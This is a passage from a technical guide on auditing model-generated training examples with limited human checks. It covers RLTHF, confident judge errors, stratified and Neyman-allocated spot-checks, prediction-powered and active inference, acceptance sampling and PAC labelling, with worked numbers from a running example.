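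With modern models, a script can convert each example into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The script then works down the ranking and skips any example whose embedding is too close to that of one already chosen. *Facility location*, which also did well in the tests by Tsvigun and colleagues, chooses a set of examples so that every example in the pool is close to one in the set. BADGE, one of the diversity methods that Kessler and colleagues tested, also takes uncertainty into account. It treats the model's own response to each example as correct and calculates how training on it would change the model's final layer. BADGE favours examples that would cause large changes, which indicate uncertainty, in different directions, which indicate that the examples are of different kinds.

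Variety matters most when the team checks examples to learn from them. When the goal is to remove errors, checking a tenth copy of a mistake is still useful because that copy also needs correcting. But the team can usually handle a family of similar errors with fewer checks by reading two or three members and regenerating the rest. Limiting checks to two examples per parent is an easy way to start and needs no embeddings.

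### RLTHF: correcting the suspicious end of a ranking

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of targeted human labelling in *RLTHF*, which stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. Their method starts with unlabelled preference pairs and aims to label the better response in each with little human work. They tested it on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts.

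The method works as follows:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. It learns the patterns that most of them share and fits labels that contradict those patterns less well.
3. For each pair, a script subtracts the reward of the response labelled worse from that of the response labelled better. A large positive difference means that the reward model agrees with the label. A difference near or below zero makes the label suspicious.
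4. The script ranks the pairs by this difference. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts the labels, it can reverse them without human help. People label the pairs just above that point.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels from the trusted upper part of the ranking. The script leaves out many of the doubtful labels in between, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

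The table shows how often the reward model agreed with the reference labels on separate test pairs:

| Labels used | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| RLTHF, with human labels for 6% (HH-RLHF) or 7% (TL;DR) of the pairs | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Whole collection relabelled by the final RLTHF reward model | 91.8% | 89.6% |

The random baseline used as many human labels as RLTHF, but for randomly chosen pairs, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, RLTHF's gain in accuracy per human label was 15.9 times the baseline's on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times on TL;DR. This implies that random labels raised accuracy by only about one point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR. Another language model compared responses and rated chatbots and summarizers trained on RLTHF's labels above those trained on a full set of human labels.

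However, the choice of pairs accounts for only part of this gain. Xu and colleagues also ran versions of the method with some parts removed, starting from the labels of a weaker model:

| Version, after five iterations | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, with no repetition and no doubtful labels left out | 75.8% | 76.0% |
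| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, accuracy stayed flat, so the reward model could not correct the labels on its own. Targeted human labels added little until the method also repeated them and left out doubtful AI labels. The random baseline apparently did neither, so the comparison favors RLTHF. This suggests that in an expansion loop, if reviewers correct 225 examples but the doubtful examples they didn't check still seed the next round, much of the benefit of a good ranking may be lost.

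The 6–7% also understates how intensively people worked, because they labelled only within a random quarter of each collection and covered about a quarter of the pairs there. The final reward model labelled the rest. On HH-RLHF, 6% is nearly 10,000 labels, eight times the entire budget in the running example. A team with a few hundred labels would do better to give them to a judge as worked examples than to train a reward model on them.

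Collecting the human labels over several iterations instead of all at once improved accuracy by up to 4.2%, because each new reward model could apply the corrections to similar pairs. Xu and colleagues saw no clear benefit from dividing the labels more finely and recommend about two batches. In round 2 of the running example, reviewers could check 110 examples, add what they learned to the judge's instructions, and then check another 115 from the new ranking.

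These tests used existing human labels in place of new reviewers. Because the original labels contain many mistakes, Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on them and reversed every label that differed from its prediction, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Models trained on the adjusted labels performed better, but the adjustment also made the reference labels easy for a reward model to predict, which probably helped RLTHF because it relies on one. The pool of examples was fixed, so a wrong label could make the next reward model less accurate but never produced new wrong pairs. The RLTHF results are therefore evidence about relabelling and not about expansion.

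### Giving people the hardest cases

Reviewers can also supply better responses where the generator fails. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model answers a fixed set of problems, an automatic test keeps the correct answers, and an outside labeller answers the problems the model got wrong. The model then trains on both kinds of answer. The paper proves that the model eventually solves almost every problem, even if only a small share β of the labeller's answers are correct, because each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − β of the unsolved problems unsolved. The proof assumes that the model can learn its training data perfectly and that the automatic test is always right.

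Amin and colleagues used a small language model as the labeller, with a fixed number of attempts per round. They gave it either the problems that the model being trained had failed or the same number of random problems. After five rounds, accuracy on new school mathematics problems was 44.6% with failed problems and 42.0% with random ones. With a less accurate labeller, the figures were 43.8% and 42.6%. On new programming problems, random selection was slightly better with both labellers. Focusing on failed problems raised accuracy on the training problems by three to ten percentage points in every comparison, but Amin and colleagues call random selection "a strong baseline".

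This supports asking people to rewrite responses in the hardest cases, though the gains are likely to be modest. It also relies on knowing which cases the model got wrong, and for examples of behaviour, the team needs human checks to find that out.

The experiments by Kessler and colleagues add a reason to check difficult examples before they become parents. When the student chose patterns with high loss, the teacher's new examples also had high loss on average. But an individual example's loss had little relation to its child's, so a script has to score every child instead of reusing its parent's score. Difficult examples make the most useful parents, but they may also be the most likely to be wrong. If reviewers check them first, the loop can keep expanding difficult examples while spreading fewer errors.

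### Confident errors

All these methods fail when the scorer gives a wrong example a high chance of being correct. Dasgupta describes a simple case in which items lie in four groups along a line, with 90% in the two outer groups. If the first random labels all come from the outer groups, the classifier places its boundary inside one of the small inner groups. After that, labels are requested only for items near the boundary, and never for the other inner group, which makes up 5% of the items and which the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. Even with unlimited labels, the classifier ends with an error of 5%, although a different threshold would get only 2.5% wrong.

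In an expansion loop, the generator and the judge may make the same mistake. If both interpret the tobacco seed's reason as "leave ethics out", the judge may give the hearing example a 97% chance of being correct. The example then goes to the bottom of the review list, so no one reads it before it becomes a parent. If the judge also learns from accepted examples, each new copy of the mistake makes it more confident. Two of NELL's programs shared a mistake in this way when both accepted "persistent cookies" as a baked good.

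To see the effect on a plan, suppose that 15 of the 45 wrong examples in round 2 are of this kind, and that the other 30 are ordinary errors that the scorer ranks well. The top 225 examples contain 27 of the ordinary errors and the top 180 contain 25. The table compares three ways to use 225 checks:

| Checks | Ordinary errors found | Confident errors found | Wrong examples left |
|---|---|---|---|
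| 225 random | 7.5 | 3.8 | 33.8 |
| 225 targeted | 27 | 0 | 18 |
| 180 targeted, 45 random from the rest | 25.3 | 0.9 | 18.8 |

Using only targeted checks leaves the fewest wrong examples in round 2. But 15 of the 18 that remain are confident errors, which the reviewers don't know exist. If the generator keeps making these errors in 1.7% of new examples and none are checked, they will make up 6.5% of round 5, or about 1,580 examples (with h = 1). Choosing 45 of the checks at random instead leaves less than one extra wrong example in round 2 and gives a 62% chance of finding at least one confident error. Doing the same in round 3 raises that chance above 90% across the two rounds. Once reviewers find one, they can describe the mistake to the judge, which moves similar examples to the top of the next ranking.

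The clearest sign of confident errors is that the judge's high probabilities are too high. If it gives each of 100 examples a 98% chance of being correct, reviewers should find about two wrong. If they find eight, the judge is failing to detect some errors. Another sign is that targeted checks find fewer errors each round while random checks find as many as before. The team might conclude from the targeted checks that the set is improving, when reviewers have only removed the errors that the scorer can detect. Other warning signs are a common cause behind the errors found in random checks and a topic in which the judge passes almost every example.

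RLTHF includes a small safeguard of this kind, in which people check a sample from the trusted end of the ranking before correcting the suspicious end. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which is enough to detect a judge that is wrong about the whole task, but probably not one that is wrong about a single topic. If a mistake affects 2% of examples, 45 random checks have a 40% chance of missing it. That chance falls to 3% with 180 checks, the total if the team makes 45 in each of rounds 2 to 5. The team can also use these random checks in the audit that estimates the error share.

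A team can also make the scorer less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes. The scorer should be a model from another developer, and should see the original principle but not the parent example or the reason the generator gave. The team can also instruct it to state the strongest objection to the response before giving a verdict. These steps don't guarantee that the two models' mistakes will be independent, since models from different developers learn from much of the same text.

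Dasgupta's remedy is to measure confidence across all the rules that still fit the labels, not only the best one. In his example, these include every threshold between the two outer groups, so the neglected inner group remains in doubt and people eventually label some of it. For examples of behaviour, the rules can be different interpretations of a principle. Someone writes two or three interpretations that fit all the seeds, such as "leave ethics out" and "don't moralize unless the user asks about ethics", and the judge grades every example under each. The betting-shop budget passes under both, but the hearing example passes only under "leave ethics out", because the founder asked what objections a public-health group would raise. This disagreement moves the hearing example to the top of the list to check, even though a judge using either interpretation alone would have been confident. The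 method only works for misreadings that someone has thought of, but errors found by random checks are a good source of new ones.

When a script can test part of an example's answer, the team can search for confident errors directly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this with mathematical solutions while training a reward model to judge each step. The researchers looked for solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since these must contain a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, where a large reward model replaced the human labellers, 80% of the selected solutions were of this kind and the rest were the highest-rated of those left. The researchers estimated that this made each label 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. A script can also test part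 of some behaviour examples, such as whether the response to the betting-shop owner contains a budget with licence fees. A response that fails the test but gets a high score from the judge should go to a reviewer first.

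## Measuring the remaining error share with a stratified spot-check

Checking only the riskiest examples establishes a minimum number of errors, but not the error share across all examples. In round 4 of the mixed plan, about 12% of the 8,100 new examples are wrong before anyone checks them. If reviewers use all 225 checks on the examples that a judge ranks as riskiest, they might find 124 errors. That is an error rate of 55%, but it applies only to the examples they checked. Dividing the 124 errors by all 8,100 examples gives 1.5%, which would be the overall error share only if every unchecked example were correct.

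*Active Testing* (2021), a paper on measuring a model's accuracy with few labels, calls this a sample-selection bias. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) gives the example of a video platform that reviews the videos with the highest risk scores first to remove bad ones quickly. The unreviewed videos then tend to have low scores. The article corrects for this by grouping the videos by score, estimating the share of bad ones in each group, and weighting each group by its size. This removes the bias if, among videos with the same score, the chance of review does not depend on whether a video is bad.

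A team that has made only targeted checks can try the same remedy, but it will know nothing about any group in which nobody has read an example. It is safer to give every example a known chance of selection before the review begins.

### Weighting each check

Suppose a script selects example i with probability π_i. Let y_i be 1 if the reviewer finds the example wrong and 0 if it is correct, and let N be the number of examples in the round. The estimated error share is

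**ê = (1/N) · Σ y_i/π_i**

where the sum runs over the checked examples. The factor 1/π_i is an *inverse-probability weight*. A wrong example with a selection probability of 0.2 adds 5 to the sum one time in five and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1, as it would if people read the whole round. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples, as long as no probability is zero.

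For example, a script might give the ten riskiest of 40 examples a selection probability of 0.2, the next ten a probability of 0.1, and the other twenty a probability of 0.05. On average, it selects four:

| Checked example | Selection probability | Weight | Verdict | Adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | Wrong | 5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 | Wrong | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 | Correct | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 20 | Correct | 0 |

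Half of the checked examples are wrong, but the estimated error share is 10/40, or 25%. Four checks are far too few for a reliable estimate. If only example 4 had been wrong, the estimate would have been 50%, because that example had little chance of being selected and so has a large weight.

The same weights can combine targeted and random checks. In round 2, one of the plans in the previous section checked the 180 riskiest of 900 examples and 45 random ones from the other 720. The 180 were certain to be selected, so each has a weight of 1, while each random check has a weight of 720/45 = 16. If reviewers find 25 errors among the 180 and one among the 45, the estimate is 25 + 16 = 41 wrong examples, or 4.6% of the round. Without weights, it would be 26 of 225, or 11.6%. After reviewers correct the 26 errors, an estimated 15 remain, for an error share of 1.7%. A second error in the random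 sample would have doubled that share, so 45 checks give only a rough estimate.

Content platforms use weighted samples of this kind. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the share of user views that goes to rule-breaking content. The system draws a new probability sample every day and selects high-risk and widely viewed content more often.

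### Forming the strata

*Stratified sampling* is a simple way to control the selection probabilities. The team divides the round into groups called strata and draws a fixed number of random examples from each. If stratum h contains N_h examples and reviewers check n_h of them, each has a selection probability of n_h/N_h. The weighted estimate then becomes

**ê = Σ (N_h/N) · p_h**

where p_h is the share of checked examples in stratum h that are wrong. Stratification prevents the sample from containing too many difficult or easy examples by chance. This makes the estimate more precise if the strata have different error rates.

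Five features are useful for sorting examples of behaviour:

| Feature | How a script can record it | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule involved | Keep the name of the principle used in the prompt | The generator may misunderstand one rule and follow the others |
| Distance from the seeds | Compare the example's embedding with that of the nearest seed | Unusual cases have no similar verified example |
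| Conflict between rules | Ask a judge whether two rules recommend different responses | The generator may apply one rule and ignore the other |
| Model uncertainty | Use the judge's probabilities or the disagreement among several judges | Doubtful examples are usually wrong more often |
| Severity | Mark topics on which a wrong response could do serious harm | The team can report dangerous errors separately |

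The script must assign every example to exactly one stratum before anyone reviews it. Splitting each feature into just two levels would produce 32 strata with about seven checks each, so the team has to combine strata. In the running example, the first stratum could contain examples that involve one rule, resemble a seed and have low judge uncertainty. The second could contain examples that are far from any seed or have high judge uncertainty, and the third could contain examples with conflicting rules.

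The hearing example would belong in the third stratum because the rule against moralizing seems to conflict with the user's request for ethical objections. Stratifying only by uncertainty would place it among the easiest examples if the judge shared the generator's misreading.

Too many strata can make the estimate less precise. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated models' accuracy from small samples of test questions. A smaller model answered each question ten times, and a script sorted the questions into strata by how much the meaning of the answers varied. The estimate's average squared error was 88.5% of that of simple random sampling with two strata, 85.8% with three, 83.7% with five and 85.5% with eight. These tests used questions with answers that a program can recognise, and Liu, Liu and colleagues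 say open-ended responses remain difficult. Three to five strata are a reasonable choice for 225 checks.

### Dividing the checks between strata

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the checks as it has of the examples. *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, also takes into account how much the verdicts vary within a stratum. If n is the total number of checks, stratum h receives

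**n_h = n · N_h S_h / Σ N_j S_j, where S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h))**

S_h is the standard deviation of the verdicts in stratum h, with each verdict counted as 0 or 1. It is largest when half the examples are wrong and zero when they are all correct or all wrong, in which case one check is enough to learn the error rate.

Suppose the three strata in round 4 contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples and have error rates of 4%, 15% and 55%. The overall error share is 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 55% = 12.4%.

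| Stratum | Examples | Error rate | S_h | N_h S_h | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4,860 | 4% | 0.196 | 952 | 135 | 96 |
| Middle | 2,430 | 15% | 0.357 | 868 | 68 | 88 |
| Hard | 810 | 55% | 0.497 | 403 | 22 | 41 |

The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true share, is approximately

√(Σ (N_h/N)² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h)

For a simple random sample, it is √(0.124 × 0.876/225), or 2.2 percentage points. The next table compares five ways to use the checks:

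| Design | Checks (easy, middle, hard) | Standard error | Expected errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Varies by chance | 2.2 points | 28 |
| Proportional | 135, 68, 22 | 2.0 points | 28 |
| Neyman | 96, 88, 41 | 1.8 points | 40 |
| Compromise | 60, 60, 105 | 2.1 points | 69 |
| Hard stratum only | 0, 0, 225 | No estimate for the round | 124 |

With Neyman allocation, about 156 checks would estimate the error share as precisely as 225 simple random ones. But even with all 225 checks allocated this way, the 95% interval around an estimate of 12.4% runs from about 8.8% to 16.0%. Correcting the 40 errors that reviewers find lowers the error share only to 11.9%.

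Neyman allocation finds 84 fewer errors than checking only the hard stratum. With h = 1 and no later checks, each correction in round 4 removes or prevents 3.85 wrong examples by the end of round 5, so using Neyman allocation leaves about 320 more wrong examples in the set. The compromise is a sensible choice when the team wants both to remove errors and to measure the remaining share, because it is slightly more precise than a simple random sample and finds about two and a half times as many errors.

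The script should draw examples individually, not by family. Errors that cluster in families do not make the standard errors above too small, because the team is estimating the share of wrong examples in a fixed round. Clustering mattered in the pilot because the team was estimating the generator's error rate.

### When unequal quotas make the estimate worse

Neyman allocation is optimal only if the team knows how much the verdicts vary in each stratum, which it has to estimate before the review. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences on datasets that people had already fully labelled. A program hid the human labels, revealed only those each method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the true average. The main tests used labels for a quarter of each dataset.

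In eight comparisons that used human preferences between responses, sampling without score strata gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional sampling from ten score-based strata. Compared with proportional quotas, unequal quotas based on the scores reduced the squared error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems. The changes across all 19 ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

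In the worst case, the automatic scorer rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certainly supported by their cited evidence. The allocation rule therefore cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to five, although people judged 23% of its answers unsupported. A judge that approves the hearing example with high confidence could likewise lead a team to check too few of the examples it approves.

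Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling when a team has no relevant human labels. By round 4, the team has verdicts from earlier rounds, which are a better basis for unequal quotas than the judge's confidence.

The team should set the quotas before it starts checking the current round. In some of the tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, a first batch of labels determined the quotas for the second, and the estimate used a simple average of both batches within each stratum. This lets an unusual first batch influence its own weight in the result. Across the 19 systems, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Verdicts from an earlier round avoid this problem because they affect the quotas but are not part of the new sample.

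### Minimum samples and the rule of three

Small samples can also distort the allocation. If reviewers checked 30 examples from the easy stratum in round 3 and found no errors, the estimated standard deviation would be zero, and Neyman allocation would assign no checks to that stratum in round 4, where it makes up 60% of the examples. Yet 30 checks have a 29% chance of finding no errors when the true error rate is 4%. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) analyses the same failure in experiments that compare two treatments, where a pilot with identical outcomes in one group leads the formula to assign nobody to that group in the main study. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that small pilots can make Neyman allocation less precise than an equal split, particularly when outcomes vary about equally within each group.

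As a simple precaution, the team can add one wrong and one correct example to each stratum's past results before calculating its quota, so that thirty clean checks give an error rate of 1/32, or 3.1%, instead of zero. The team should also set a minimum of 20 to 30 checks per stratum. An unbiased estimate requires only one check per stratum and a standard error requires two, but intervals based on so few checks are unreliable. In one test by Liu, Zou and colleagues, which divided 100 labels unequally between ten strata, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 85.5% of the time.

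The standard error formula also fails when reviewers find no errors, because it gives zero. The *rule of three* provides an upper limit instead. If n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from ln(1/0.05), the formula for clean audits with δ set to 5%. If 96 checks in the easy stratum are all clean, its error rate could still be as high as about 3.1%, which would mean 150 wrong examples, or 1.9% of the round.

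If all 225 checks are clean, the limit for the whole round is 1.3% with proportional allocation and about 1.8% with Neyman allocation. The Neyman limit is higher because that method checks a smaller proportion of the easy stratum, where errors could remain undetected. Proportional quotas are therefore the better choice for a team that expects very few errors.

### Rare but severe errors

An average error share gives the same weight to dangerous advice as to an awkward tone. If one in a thousand examples gives dangerous advice, round 4 contains about eight of them, and a random sample of 225 has an 80% chance of missing them all. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 examples and find no dangerous advice. That is more than twice the team's budget for all five rounds.

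Putting dangerous topics in a separate stratum makes the task manageable. If these topics make up 2% of round 4, the stratum has 162 examples. Checking 60 and finding no errors is enough to show that at most 5% of the stratum, or about eight examples, is wrong. Reading all 162 takes 13.5 hours and removes every error that reviewers recognise. The result should be reported separately from the average, since even eight errors in this stratum would add only 0.1 percentage points to the round's error share.

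This works only if the script can recognise the dangerous topics. A request about storing cleaning products may look harmless and still receive a response that recommends mixing two of them. Errors like this remain in the ordinary strata, where the 3,000-check calculation still applies. If reviewers find one, the team should add its topic to the severe stratum before the next round.

### Stratum rates that go stale

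A stratum's error rate can change between rounds, for instance after new guidance. The team can use old rates to set quotas but should not include them in the estimate for a new round.

Suppose the easy stratum's error rate rises from 1% in round 3 to 4% in round 4, while the other rates stay the same. Quotas based on the old rates would be 62, 111 and 52, which give a standard error of 1.9 points, close to the best possible 1.8. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that a stratified estimate is unbiased for any choice of strata and quotas, as long as each stratum receives at least one check. But if the team skipped the easy stratum in round 4 and assumed its error rate was still 1%, the estimate would be 10.6% instead of 12.4%, no matter how many checks it made in the other strata.

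The sizes of the strata also change. By round 5, more examples may be far from the seeds or involve conflicting rules. If the shares became 50%, 30% and 20% with the same error rates, the overall error share would rise from 12.4% to 17.5%. The script can count the examples in each stratum without taking any of the reviewers' time, so the team should use the current sizes each round. It should also keep the definitions of the strata fixed between rounds, or it won't be able to tell whether a rate has changed or examples have moved to another stratum.

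### Prediction-powered inference

A judge's scores can be used directly in the estimate as well as to form strata. *Prediction-powered inference* averages the judge's predictions over the whole round and uses human verdicts on a random sample to correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge gives the 8,100 examples an average 9.0% chance of being wrong. In a random sample of 225, it predicts 8.4% on average, but reviewers find 12.4% wrong. The judge's predictions are 4.0 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 9.0% + 4.0% = 13.0%.

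*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general form. If f_i is the prediction for example i and λ is the weight given to the predictions, the estimate is

λ · (average f_i over the examples without human verdicts) + (average of y_i − λf_i over the checked examples)

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary human average. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. With the best λ and a large unchecked pool, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and human verdicts. At a correlation of 0.5, 225 checks give the same precision as 300 without predictions. At 0.3, the same 225 checks are equivalent to only about 247. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that uninformative predictions leave the required number of checks unchanged.

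Model and human judgments of free text can be weakly correlated. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between two chatbot responses 68.34% of the time. If people and the model each choose the first response about half the time, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 and would save about 13% of the human labels.

### Active statistical inference

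*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that prediction-powered inference does not use the predictions to choose which items people label. Labels may therefore go to items that the model already predicts accurately. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the predictions for both purposes. Their estimate of the error share is

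**(1/N) · [Σ f_i + Σ (y_i − f_i)/π_i]**

where the first sum covers the whole round and the second covers only the checked examples. The best selection probabilities are proportional to the expected size of the judge's mistake on each example. If all the probabilities are equal, the method is the same as prediction-powered inference.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey about the 2020 US presidential election, estimating how many people approved of Joe Biden's post-election messaging. For the same precision, the method needed over 85% fewer answers than a simple random sample and about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference. However, the predictive model was trained on half of the survey data, far more than a new expansion project would have. When the model was trained on only ten answers and never updated, active selection could do worse than random selection.

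The main danger is that the judge is confident but wrong. Suppose it predicts that the hearing example is correct with a probability of 97%. For two possible verdicts, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as twice the smaller probability, which is 0.06 here. If the average uncertainty in round 4 is 0.3, the script selects this example with a probability of only 1 in 180. If the example is actually wrong and reviewers happen to check it, it adds 180 wrong examples to the estimate, or 2.2 points. Averaging each example's usual probability with the uniform one raises the chance to 1 in 60 and lowers the weight from 180 to 60. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the proportions of this mixture by estimating which ones give the smallest variance, and move closer to uniform sampling when that estimate may be wrong.

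Stratification already captures much of the benefit of these methods. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that after proportional sampling from ten strata, even the best fixed linear correction using the scores reduced the squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. They also adapted the method of Li and colleagues to the 19 question-answering systems, with 250 labels for each. The adapted method was more precise than its uniform-selection version for 18 systems, but more precise than the simple stratified average for only four. It also exceeded the budget in about 48% of runs, because it controls only the expected number of labels. A team limited to exactly 225 checks would do better to start with fixed quotas in a few strata.

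## Deciding whether a round may seed the next

After a spot-check estimates a round's error share, the team still has to decide whether the round's examples may become parents. If the estimate is 4% with a 95% interval from 2% to 7%, a team with a tolerance of 5% could argue for either answer. The team should therefore choose its decision rule before anyone reads the sample.

The simplest rule is to check n random examples and accept the round if at most c of them are wrong. This is *acceptance sampling*, which the US military first used to judge deliveries of equipment. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to batches of labelled data.

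### Choosing the sample size and the number of errors allowed

The rule can accept a bad round or hold back a good one. The earlier audit, which requires 92 clean checks (c = 0), accepts a round that is 5% wrong less than 1% of the time, but it also holds back a round that is only 1% wrong 60% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few errors reduces this waste:

| Errors allowed (c) | Checks (n) | Chance of passing if 5% is wrong | If 2% is wrong | If 1% is wrong |
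|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 0.9% | 16% | 40% |
| 1 | 130 | 1.0% | 26% | 63% |
| 2 | 165 | 1.0% | 36% | 77% |
| 3 | 198 | 1.0% | 44% | 86% |
| 5 | 259 | 1.0% | 58% | 95% |

If 1% of every round is wrong, the chance that all five rounds pass rises from about 1% with c = 0 to 47% with c = 3. The plan with c = 3 takes 990 checks over five rounds, while c = 5 would take 1,295, more than the whole budget. Small rounds need somewhat fewer checks than the table shows. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact calculation when the sample is more than about a tenth of the batch.

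Reviewers can stop and reject a round as soon as they find more than the c errors allowed. With c = 3 and a round in which 12% of examples are wrong, they find the fourth error after about 33 checks on average, so rejecting a clearly bad round takes few checks.

Even if a plan has only a 1% chance of accepting a bad round, far more than 1% of the rounds it accepts can be bad if most rounds are bad. If 90 of 100 rounds are 5% wrong and the other ten are 1% wrong, the 92-check plan accepts an average of about 0.8 bad rounds and four good ones, so about one accepted round in six is bad.

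Almost every round in the running example will fail until people have corrected some of its examples, and acceptance sampling does not identify which ones to correct.

### PAC labelling

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) combines the test with the corrections. Its method, PAC labelling, keeps a model's labels where the model is confident and has people label the rest. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction τ of the finished batch is wrong. In an expansion loop, keeping the model's label means leaving a generated example as it is.

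The method works as follows:

1. A script gives every example an uncertainty score, such as a judge's estimate of the chance that it is wrong.
2. The script draws a random sample for people to check. Selection probabilities may differ between examples if the script applies inverse-probability weights.
3. For each possible threshold u, the script estimates L(u), the share of the whole round that is wrong and has an uncertainty of at most u. These are the errors that would remain if people corrected everything above u.
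4. The script calculates an upper confidence bound for each L(u), which is at least as high as the true value with probability 1 − δ.
5. Starting from the lowest score, the script finds the first threshold at which the bound exceeds τ. People review every example at or above that threshold.

If every example is equally likely to be selected, a team can do this with the table above. It checks 198 random examples and sorts them from least to most uncertain. The 198-check plan allows three errors, so the bound first exceeds 5% at the fourth wrong example. The team accepts everything less uncertain than that example without review, and people review the rest.

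Suppose round 1 is fully correct, so 45 of the 900 examples in round 2 are wrong, and the riskiest quarter of the ranking contains 27 of them, as in the earlier example. The other 18 are 2% of the round. Four errors in 198 checks is also about 2%, so the threshold usually falls near the edge of the riskiest quarter. Reviewers read those 225 examples, about 50 of which were already in the sample, for a total of about 370 checks. About 14 wrong examples remain, or 1.6% of the round. This is well below 5% because the bound allows for a sample that contains unusually few errors by chance.

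Round 3 takes more checks. If h = 1 and the ranking is equally good, about 6.5% of its 2,700 examples are wrong before checking, and the same procedure takes about 1,240 checks. The team has only about 530 checks left after reading all of round 1 and applying PAC labelling to round 2.

### Why trying many thresholds needs no correction

Round 4 has up to 8,100 possible thresholds. Testing that many hypotheses normally requires a much stricter standard for each. If the team divided a 1% failure probability among them, even a sample with no errors would need about 272 checks instead of 92.

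PAC labelling avoids this because L(u) is monotone. Raising the threshold lets more examples through unread, so the number of remaining errors can't fall. Let u* be the first threshold at which the true L(u) exceeds τ. Any choice at or below u* is safe, because people review everything from that point up. The script can make an unsafe choice only by passing u*, which requires the bound there to be at most τ although the true value is higher. The procedure therefore fails only if the bound at u* fails, and the chance of that is at most δ. The team doesn't need to know u* for this guarantee to hold.

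### Savings and poor uncertainty scores

Candès and colleagues tested the method on three text-annotation tasks with labels from GPT-4o, using the model's own statements of confidence as scores. They set τ = δ = 5% and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. For comparison, they also had people label every text for which the model stated an uncertainty of at least 10%:

| Task | Error with AI labels only | Human labels saved by PAC labelling | Error, 95th percentile | Human labels saved by the fixed 10% threshold | Error |
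|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% |

The fixed threshold saved more work but exceeded the tolerance on two of the three tasks. PAC labelling stayed within the tolerance every time, but people still had to label 72% to 86% of the texts. A simpler bound, valid only for large samples, raised the savings to 16% to 32% and the 95th-percentile error to 5.2% to 5.9%. On the bias task, a program that learned to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the saving to 42%. Training that program requires a small set of fully labelled examples.

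Poor uncertainty scores increase the amount of review needed but do not weaken the guarantee. If the ranking in round 2 were no better than random order, the fourth wrong example in the sample would typically appear about 40% of the way up. Reviewers would then have to read the top 60% of the round, 540 examples instead of 225. Confident errors also count towards the bound, because the random sample includes low-uncertainty examples such as the hearing example. If these errors make up more than about 2% of the round and rank at the bottom, reviewers will have to read nearly everything.

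Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, measured how much the choice of score affects labelling cost. On logic puzzles, PAC labelling with a fast model saved 44% of the cost when the scores came from the model's token probabilities, but only 1% when the model stated its own confidence. With a slower reasoning model, the same change of score turned a 45% saving into a 22% loss, apparently because people reviewed almost everything and the model's output added to the cost. The average error stayed below the 5% target in all these tests.

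A team can sometimes improve the scores with only a small labelled sample. Candès and colleagues grouped the news articles by source into five clusters and used such a sample to adjust the model's confidence within each cluster. This raised the saving on the bias task from 13.7% to 16.7%. A team could group examples of behaviour by the rules they illustrate.

### Selective auto-labelling

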